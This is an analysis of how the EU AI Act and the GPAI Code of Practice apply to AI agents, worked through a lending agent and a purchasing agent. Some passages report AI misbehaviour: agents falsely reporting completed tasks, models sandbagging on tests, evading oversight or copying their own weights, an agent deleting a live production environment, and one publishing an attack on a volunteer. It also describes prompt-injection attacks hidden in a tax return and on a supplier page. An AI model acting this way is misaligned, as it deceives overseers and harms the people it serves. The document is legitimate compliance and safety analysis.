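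- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a "safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every loan. It has no lending rule like the one for remote biometric identification, which generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions also applies, and a bank that relies on one of its exceptions must usually offer applicants human intervention.

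Suppose the agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and an employee spends six minutes reviewing each one. The reviews would take 200 hours a day, which is a full eight-hour day for 25 people. The table compares this arrangement with others, using invented figures.

| Arrangement | Staff time per day | What staff can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every decision, six minutes each | 200 hours (25 people) | Any wrong letter they recognise | High cost, and reviewers may start approving out of habit |
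| Review of every decision, one minute each | About 33 hours (4 to 5 people) | Obvious errors | Too little time to check the records |
| Approval of 300 selected decisions and 100 random ones, six minutes each | 40 hours (5 people) | Wrong letters among those 400 | Errors outside the selection get through |
| Monitoring with power to halt | 16 hours (2 people) | Further errors once they notice a pattern | Single errors usually go unnoticed |

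Even when people review every decision, the result depends on what they see and how much time they have. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will not notice that the agent fetched the wrong Tomás Vidal's record. Reviewers with one minute per file can override the agent but have little opportunity to find a reason to, so it is doubtful that they oversee it "effectively". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a warning in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's related concern that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent.

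If the bank reviews selected decisions, it could require approval for refusals close to the threshold, files with conflicting records and unusually large loans. Ordinary software should apply these criteria, because a model used to flag its own doubtful cases will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. The random sample helps the bank find errors that the criteria miss. Waiting for approval need not slow the agent much. Nannini and colleagues recommend pausing only the steps that depend on the action under review, so the agent can work on the next file while Tomás's letter awaits approval.

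Monitoring requires the fewest people but allows errors to accumulate. The agent sends 250 letters an hour over an eight-hour day, so a fault that staff notice after two hours has already affected 500 applicants. The bank could hold each day's letters until the evening, so that if staff halted the agent at three o'clock, none would have gone out.

In a safe state, this agent would send no letters and start no new queries, and every unfinished application would have a clear status so that an employee could take over. If the bank simply cut the agent off, Tomás might be recorded as refused without being sent a letter.

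The text of Article 14 does not rule out any of these arrangements. For home loans, the most defensible choice is probably to have staff approve selected decisions, monitor the agent and be able to halt it. With monitoring alone, staff can stop the agent, but their power to override it "in any particular situation" is of little use if they never look at individual cases before the letters go out. Nannini and colleagues consider after-the-fact review insufficient where irreversible actions would leave an unacceptable risk. A bank can withdraw a mistaken refusal, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat. An authority might accept monitoring alone for small loans if the letters were held back long enough for staff to intervene, although no authority has yet ruled on this.

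Oversight also has to work when the model does not follow its instructions. Nannini and colleagues note that a model's training text contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and that later training may have rewarded such behaviour. They also cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. Recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The bank's letter software should therefore reject any letter that lacks a required approval, and the overseers' screen should take its figures from that software instead of the agent's reports.

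### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, and its provider must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. Some of the lending agent's tasks have a correct answer, such as working out how much an applicant already owes. The accuracy of its lending decisions is harder to measure, because the bank finds out whether borrowers repay but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have. The company would need separate measures for the individual steps and for the final decision.

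The agent must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from its interaction with people and other systems. If the credit register changes its data format, the agent should stop and ask for help instead of guessing. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 15 requires measures against feedback loops. An agent that learned from its own past refusals could repeat an early mistake about self-employed applicants thousands of times.

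Article 15 also covers attacks by outsiders. In an attack known as prompt injection, an applicant might upload a tax return with hidden instructions for the agent to treat the stated income as verified. The Act's list of attacks includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes the hidden instructions fairly well. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act lists only older types of attack, but the list is not exhaustive.

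A model may ignore its instructions, so to defend against attacks the company should follow Nannini and colleagues' advice and limit what the agent's tools can do, for example by letting the agent read the credit register but not change it. This would not stop an attack that misuses a permission the agent needs, such as approving loans. To prevent that, the company could have separate software check the stated income against tax authority data.

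### Conformity assessment and later changes

Before selling the agent, the company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the agent meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the company makes this assessment itself for lending, as for all uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. The agent may therefore decide on Tomás's loan without an independent body having examined it, although the Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses. After the assessment, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system.

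The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports. If the bank had built the agent itself, complying with financial governance rules would count as meeting most of this duty, but not the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if only the current customer will use the modified system. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The table applies this definition to some possible changes.

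| Change to the agent | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bank raises the minimum income within a range the company tested | No | The company foresaw the change |
| The company installs a new model version that passes tests set out in the initial assessment | Probably not | The company planned the change and its limits |
| The company switches to another maker's model without such a plan | Probably | Accuracy, security and oversight may all be affected |
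| The agent starts reading applicants' social media | Probably | The new data creates risks that nobody assessed |
| The company also sells the agent for pricing life insurance | Yes, unless the initial assessment covered this | The intended purpose changes |

The Act does not specify how detailed the plan for a new model must be. A statement that the company may change the model at any time would make the definition of a substantial modification almost meaningless. A plan that names the tests, the minimum results and the permitted kinds of change is much more likely to count. The company should also fix the model version in its contract with the model's maker, or an update could change the agent's behaviour without the company knowing. If the bank makes a substantial modification, it takes over the provider's duties.

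Behaviour can also drift without a deliberate update. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent is not substantially modified when it chooses among documented tools or retrieves documents, provided the company foresaw and tested this, but it may be when learning changes the model's weights during use. The hardest cases are agents that gradually change through stored memories or find new ways to combine their tools. To detect drift, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment.

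They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. This overstates current law, because the requirements do not yet apply to lending. The conclusion is more persuasive as a prediction for December 2027, because a provider that cannot tell whether its agent still matches the version it assessed will struggle to show that the agent complies. The company could avoid much of the problem by keeping the same model version and deleting the agent's memory after each loan application.

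### Monitoring after sale and serious incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The Rotterdam company would need figures from all its client banks, such as refusal rates, staff overrides and failed register queries. With data from ten banks, the company could recognise a pattern of refusing self-employed applicants that a single bank might miss because it sees only a few such refusals. If the company has reason to believe that the agent no longer complies, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent and inform the banks.

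Article 73 also requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A single miscalculated income would rarely qualify. If the agent systematically refused loans to women on parental leave, it would probably breach EU rules against discrimination.

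The provider must report an incident once it has established that the agent caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Shorter limits apply to deaths and to some large-scale incidents. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A saved copy of the agent's earlier state lets the provider repair the agent without destroying the evidence. The makers of the most capable models have a separate duty to report incidents.

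### What the bank has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers. The bank must follow the company's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who needs a director's permission to halt the agent probably lacks the authority, and one who has to approve 400 files a day probably lacks the support.

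The bank must also monitor the agent. If the bank has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and inform the company and the authority. It must report any serious incident it identifies, first to the company. Banks that comply with the governance rules of financial services law automatically meet the monitoring duty, and they keep the logs with their other financial records. They must still assign competent people to oversee the agent.

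The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to make, or help make, decisions about them, even if an employee makes the final decision. A sentence on the application form would be a sensible way to tell Tomás. The Article 50 disclosure concerns direct interaction with AI, so he may not learn from it that AI also assesses his finances.

Unlike the private employer in the hiring case, the bank has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the agent. Article 27 covers deployers of systems that evaluate creditworthiness, and Recital 96 mentions banks. The assessment describes how the bank will use the agent, including for how long and how often, and identifies the groups it may affect and the specific risks to them. It also describes the human oversight and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.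 The affected groups might include self-employed people and recent immigrants with short credit histories.

The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority. In similar cases, the bank can reuse an earlier assessment, and since the Omnibus it can also refer to or copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the assessment for being periodic when agents need continuous monitoring. The bank does have to update the assessment when one of its elements changes, but it needs working monitoring to notice the change.

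Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Tomás would need more detail than "Our AI system assessed your application as too risky." The deployer might tell him that the agent calculated his average monthly income at €1,900, that the loan required €2,300, and that an employee checked the calculation before the letter went out. He could then point out that the agent had missed one of his tax returns.

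The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. For consumer loans like Tomás's, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation and human review of automated assessments. The Directive's rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, so he may be able to use them before the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect.

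The bank must also comply with DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. Nannini and colleagues note that suppliers of agents to banks may count as technology service providers under DORA. The Rotterdam company can therefore expect its contracts to cover security, testing and incident reports long before December 2027.

### Do the requirements fit agents?

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that Article 14 assumes people can understand what an agent is doing and halt or reverse its actions. Some agents act too quickly for that, and some of their actions cannot be undone. They report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour outage in one region of the company's cloud service. Stopping the agent after the deletion would not have restored the service. The lending agent is easier to control because its letters can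 wait until evening. An agent that paid out instant loans would be harder to control, since a borrower might spend the money within minutes.

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, the 2026 paper by Nannini and colleagues, makes the related criticism that EU product law treats a modification as a single event, such as a software update, after which someone can reassess the product. An agent that changes a little every day has no obvious point for reassessment. The paper calls this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. It adds that reliable methods for measuring drift in multi-agent systems do not yet exist, so even a willing provider may be unable to produce the evidence.

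One reply is that lawmakers deliberately made the requirements technology-neutral. Nannini and colleagues themselves explain that a functional definition does not need constant revision as AI changes. Article 14 already ties oversight to a system's level of autonomy, and Article 9 allows a provider to solve the problem through design, for instance by delaying letters or payments. If an agent has no safe state and its provider cannot create one, the requirements may keep it out of lending, which could be the right result.

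This is a good answer to the claim that the Act cannot apply to agents, but it does not tell a provider how many decisions its customers must review or how much drift is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that complies with a standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, so an authority has to prove that it does not comply.

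The standards are still incomplete. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced the publication of the first one, which covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force since 14 October 2026. The standard helps the Rotterdam company organise its work under Article 17, but it does not define adequate oversight or accuracy.

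CEN submitted the logging standard for public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and lists its publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to lending. The enquiry draft covers only logging, although Nannini and colleagues described the standard in April as also covering transparency and human oversight. The Commission has also asked for a standard on human oversight. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) is a draft standard on cybersecurity.

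To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on several delayed standards if the enquiry is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry will then go into the next version. The first versions may therefore leave known problems with agents unresolved. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report in which The Future Society expects that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

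Until the standards are ready, providers can use guidance from national authorities. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published several guides, including *Conformity assessment guideline* and *Human oversight guideline*. It describes the conformity guide as non-binding, practical help for the interim.

The delay to December 2027 is the other reply to the critics, because it gives standards bodies a chance to address agents explicitly, as Gardhouse and Oueslati recommend. But it leaves applicants less protected in the meantime. If the bank starts using the agent in early 2027, data protection and consumer credit law will protect Tomás, but nobody will have to show that the agent meets Articles 9 to 15. The exemption for systems already on the market could prolong this gap beyond the deadline.

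## The general-purpose model behind the agent

The requirements for the lending agent apply to the companies that sell and use the finished system. The company that makes the general-purpose model inside an agent has separate duties. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

Suppose a start-up in Kraków sells a purchasing agent to small factories. The agent asks suppliers for quotes, compares them and orders parts. In its first year, the start-up uses a large American company's model through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the American company's computers, and the start-up's software exchanges messages with it. In the second year, the start-up downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numerical values learned in training) are public, and trains it further on purchasing correspondence.

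In the first year, the American company is the provider of the model and the start-up is the provider of the agent. The start-up writes the agent's instructions and connects the agent to email and a payment service. Neither step changes the model, so neither makes the start-up a model provider.

### What the model's provider owes under Article 53

The European Commission lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

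- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of the use of their works;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

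A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, under Article 54.

The information for builders matters most to the start-up, and the American company must supply it even if the start-up never asks. It covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy, its architecture and input formats, the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include test results, which belong to the technical documentation for the authorities. But Article 53(1)(b) also requires the information to enable builders to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, so the start-up has a good argument for asking how often the model invents a supplier's reply or misreads a price list.

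Only providers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangerous behaviour and make them safer. Article 53 does not impose these duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the duties of model providers. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under them, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria are indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even at 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with fewer than 10^23.

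The guidelines also treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until its retirement, however much its provider develops it. Providers with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that period to the model's entire lifecycle. A provider could apparently train such a model in 2026 to use a browser and work alone for hours, and still have until August 2027 to comply.

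### Open-weight models and the open-source exemption

The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from preparing technical documentation, giving information to builders and appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the content used for training, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about that content.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions. The European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it permits only non-commercial use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to sign a separate agreement. It may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. The provider may sell optional support, but may not charge for the model itself or offer it only on its own paid platform.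 The provider must also publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

If the start-up chose a model that met all these conditions, it could not use Article 53 to demand more information than the maker had published.

The start-up should also check whether the model's licence covers the EU. If a maker supplies its model only outside the EU and has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Commission regards a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market as the model's provider. The start-up would then have to meet the Article 53 duties for that model.

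The exemption never applies to models with systemic risk. Whether the start-up's new model is one of these depends first on arithmetic.

### Working out the training compute

Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For many language models, the European Commission accepts this approximation:

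training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Calculating a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, one would count only the active ones.

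The start-up's open-weight model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

A provider can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used. Ten thousand chips, each running at 50% of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would take about 28 days to reach the same total.

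The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure in the provider's best judgement. It also sets out what to count:

| Count | Leave out |
|---|---|
| All computing that directly updates the parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including the samples the provider discards | Synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
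| Training of any earlier models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one | Training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns by distillation |
| Further training before and after release | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the distilled model's total, so a distilled model can be very capable and still fall below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

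The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notification will often be due before training starts. The maker may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example because it is no longer among the most advanced. This could be a serious argument for a model at 1.2 × 10^25, since the Commission expects the level of the "most advanced models" to rise over time and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The Commission will not accept that safeguards have made the model safe. Until the Commission accepts a different argument, the maker must comply in full, and the start-up is entitled to the maker's documentation.

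### When further training makes the start-up a model provider

The start-up trains the downloaded model on another 100 billion tokens of quotes, orders and supplier correspondence. This takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of the original training compute.

The Act does not specify how much someone must change a model to become a provider. The European Commission considers them a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for the modification is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For this model, that is 4 × 10^24 operations, so the start-up could train on 3.3 trillion tokens before reaching it. A Commission spokesperson quoted by the technology news site The Stack said that many European businesses modify existing models, and that a small modification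 should not burden them unduly.

Companies often train agents on practice tasks, where the model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. The guidelines do not name this method, but the rule on discarded synthetic data suggests that the computation used for failed attempts counts too. If the start-up's model generated a trillion tokens of attempts, that would add about 4 × 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. The total would still be only a little over 4% of the computation used for the original training.

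The result can be different if the start-up cannot know or estimate how much compute the original training used. The Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for all others. For example, a smaller open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so it falls below the systemic-risk line. Training it on another 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 operations. That is less than 1% of the original compute, but it exceeds the threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22. The start-up would therefore become a model provider if the maker kept the number of training tokens secret and the start-up had no way to estimate it.

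| Model and further training | Compute for the further training | Line for becoming a provider | Start-up becomes a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^24 | No |
| Same, original compute unknown | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Same, original compute unknown | 4.2 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

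The Commission almost certainly did not want the last result, and a start-up in this position could argue that the criterion is only indicative. It would be simpler to ask the maker for the figure before starting. The maker has to record its computing resources for the authorities, but the list of information for builders does not include them.

If the start-up became the provider of a model without systemic risk, its documentation, copyright policy and training summary would need to cover only its own modification. If it became the provider of a model with systemic risk, it would have to notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55, which few start-ups could manage.

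Training through an API, where the customer submits examples and the model maker runs the training, is a borderline case. The Commission says that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor, which suggests that the American company, rather than the start-up, would be modifying the model.

The main weakness of the one-third criterion is that compute measures the size of a change but is a poor guide to whether it makes the model more dangerous. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of 1% of the original training compute. The underlying test includes changes in systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat whoever made the change as a provider, but a company that relied on the indicative figure would not expect this. The criterion also does not count changes to agents that involve no training,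 such as connecting a model to a bank account, which may change what it can do more than training it on another trillion tokens would.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must conclude, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the model's parameter count, data, and reach. Reach is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

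The criterion in Annex XIII that concerns agents is point (e), which covers evaluations of a model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to. A distilled model that could plan and carry out a month's work by itself would be an obvious candidate for designation as a model with systemic risk.

It is less clear whose tools count. If the American company trains its model to use a browser and supplies one with it, browser use is plainly a feature of the model as sold. The payment service, however, belongs to the start-up's agent. If tools added by customers could count towards designation, a provider might become subject to the systemic-risk duties because of products it had never seen. The better reading is probably that the Commission should consider tools that the provider supplies or that customers can be expected to connect.

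The duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons.

### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice require for agents

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary GPAI Code of Practice.

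The chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) states that it concerns models, not AI systems. But it adds that risk assessment should cover, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may integrate the model. The chapter covers agents in this way and has no separate part on them.

**Identifying risks.** Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of such risks, many of which describe agents. The capabilities it lists include operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight and using tools, which covers operating a computer. The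 tendencies include colluding with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legally protected interests. The appendix also lists circumstances such as access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems.

**Evaluation.** Under Measure 3.2, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. They must also try to bring out the model's full capabilities, which the Code calls elicitation. The European Commission cites the passage on elicitation in Appendix 3.2 as covering agentic use. A test in a chat window would reveal little about how the purchasing agent's model behaves with an inbox, a browser and a budget, so evaluators would need to test it in a similar setup. They also have to account for models that detect a test and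 deliberately perform worse, which Samwald and colleagues include in their definition of deception.

Signatories must define measurable levels of risk in advance and apply a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not continue developing, selling or using the model until they have reduced the risk. They explain their decision on whether to proceed in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must also describe their assumptions about how others will build the model into systems. If a signatory later gives the model new tools, or the model's use in AI systems changes materially, the report may need an update. If the signatory makes a change that undermines its earlier justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

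**Mitigation.** Measure 5.1 lists examples of safeguards, such as filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. Point 7, which is specifically about agents, mentions ways for agents to identify the model they run on, special communication protocols, and tools for monitoring incidents. A signatory can choose other safeguards, but whatever it chooses has to withstand deliberate attacks, including further training meant to remove the safeguards.

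**Security.** Signatories must protect the model against theft, including by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They must also plan for insider threats, which the Code defines to include AI models, such as a model that copies its own parameters out of secure storage. These duties end once the provider publishes the parameters, so they do not cover the start-up's downloaded model.

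Commitment 8 concerns who inside the provider is responsible for systemic risk. One way to comply is to assign risk monitoring to a senior manager who does not also run research or product development, so the executive who wants to launch a new computer-use feature would not be the one checking its risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and provides a detailed checklist for dividing up the responsibilities.

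### Reporting incidents at the level of the model

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines for an initial report, which run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| What the incident led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
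| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The American company must report an incident even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause, or if the model's role was indirect. Suppose the purchasing agent orders the wrong pressure valves and a factory's boiler explodes. If the explosion only destroys the building, the company has 15 days from the time it learns of its model's role to send a first report, or ten days if a worker dies. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the model's outputs and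 the inputs that led to them.

But the American company may never hear of the explosion, because the start-up's agent is not high-risk and the Act therefore does not require the start-up to report anything. Samwald and colleagues want each signatory to search media reports and incident databases and to tell builders and users how to report problems to it. A provider that serves its model through an API may also keep logs it can use to reconstruct what happened. The maker of the downloaded model has no such logs, because the model runs on the start-up's computers.

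A signatory does not have to file a separate report on a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The signatory may still have to revise its Model Report because of one.

### Who has signed the Code

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

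Those companies have the same legal duties as signatories if they place models on the EU market. As with the code on marking AI-generated content, the European Commission expects them to justify their own methods and may send them more requests for information than signatories. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

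If a model's provider hasn't signed the Code, a builder will usually find it harder to learn how the provider has handled autonomy and tool use. Signatories must publish summaries of their Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### What each company can foresee and inspect

The model's provider can test the model in depth, but it does not know every agent that customers will build. The start-up cannot inspect the model's parameters if it uses the model through an API. If it downloads the parameters, it sees billions of numbers but cannot tell from them why the model chose one supplier over another.

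Staes-Polet proposes dividing the work according to what each company knows. The model's provider would identify broad ways harm could arise, the agent's provider would work out specific scenarios, and the deployer would have the simplest task, much like filling in a form. He places particular responsibility on model providers because they have the most resources and technical expertise.

For the purchasing agent, such a division might look like this:

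| Possible failure | What the model's provider can do | What the start-up can do |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to buy from that supplier | Train and test the model to resist such instructions | Restrict payments to approved suppliers |
| The agent orders 4,000 valves instead of 400 | Measure how reliably the model handles quantities | Set a spending limit and require approval above it |
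| Further training weakens the model's refusals | Test how well its safeguards survive further training | Repeat the safety tests after its own training |
| A customer uses the agent to gather dangerous chemicals in small orders | Train the model to refuse, and monitor API use | Look for suspicious patterns across orders |
| Agents at 50 factories react to a rumour and all order the same part | Test how copies of the model behave together | Limit unusual orders, though it sees only its own customers |

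The Act makes only part of this compulsory. If the model has systemic risk, its provider must address the dangers in the left-hand column that are serious enough to be systemic. Since the purchasing agent is not high-risk, the Act does not require the start-up to set a spending limit or look for suspicious orders. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise this imbalance, particularly for misuse, because only model providers must address misuse, while providers of agents have general cybersecurity duties at most. In the case of the chemical orders, each conversation with a supplier could look innocent to the model's provider, while the start-up has the complete order list but no duty under the Act to check it.

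The gap is wider below the systemic-risk threshold. If the start-up used the smaller 70-billion-parameter model and the Commission had not designated that model as having systemic risk, neither company would have to carry out safety tests under the Act. The bans and Article 50 would still apply to the agent.

Contracts work reasonably well to fill the gap left by the current division when the model is offered through an API. The American company can require spending limits in its terms and cut off a customer that ignores them. Samwald and colleagues also encourage agreements between providers and builders to share information about risks. Contracts work badly for open-weight models, whose makers may not know who their users are and have no practical way to cut them off.

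Much therefore depends on how many agents a provider should have foreseen. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in February 2026, an agent using the software OpenClaw wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. No model provider could have predicted that particular agent or dispute, but a provider could foresee that people would give its model the means to publish text and leave it unsupervised, and it could test how the model reacts when someone blocks its goal.

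The European Commission's one-third criterion also suggests a broad view of what is foreseeable. The Commission justifies full duties for large modifiers by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how their modifications change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider remains responsible for foreseeing the effects of smaller modifications, including most of the training that companies do to build agents. Applying this to every narrow product would be demanding, but it would be reasonable for common types of agent, such as those that browse, send email, write code or make payments.

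### Proposals for guidance on agents

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to tell providers of models with systemic risk three things: what they must assess when considering the "foreseeable" use of their models in agents, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control for an agent, and how to handle risks that arise only when agents interact. They point out that these duties already apply, so guidance on them is more urgent than guidance on high-risk systems.

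The hardest question is how to handle risks that arise from many agents acting together. If 50 purchasing agents drive up the price of a valve, no single order is harmful, and the companies may have used different models. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, the Code acknowledges such risks but doesn't explain what mitigating them requires or whether model providers are responsible for doing so. The agent identifiers and protocols listed in Measure 5.1 are a start, but the list doesn't specify when a provider needs them, and they only work if other companies adopt them too.

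Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The European Commission says the AI Office is monitoring developments and will consider strategies for the risks of agents "if need be". The Commission has put out a tender for technical assistance, part of which covers evaluating the safety and security of agents. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for input on evaluating models with systemic risk.

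This cautious approach makes some sense, because methods for testing agents are changing quickly and detailed rules could soon be out of date. But the AI Office could answer the question about foreseeable use now by naming the common types of agent that every provider should test for. This guidance would immediately affect signatories, because the Code requires them to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. It could not require the start-up in Kraków to set a spending limit, because that would take a change to the Act.

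## Who enforces the rules, followed through one complaint

The European Commission's AI Office and national market surveillance authorities share enforcement of the Act. Which one has authority over an agent depends mainly on who made its model, and the people the agent contacts usually do not know who did.

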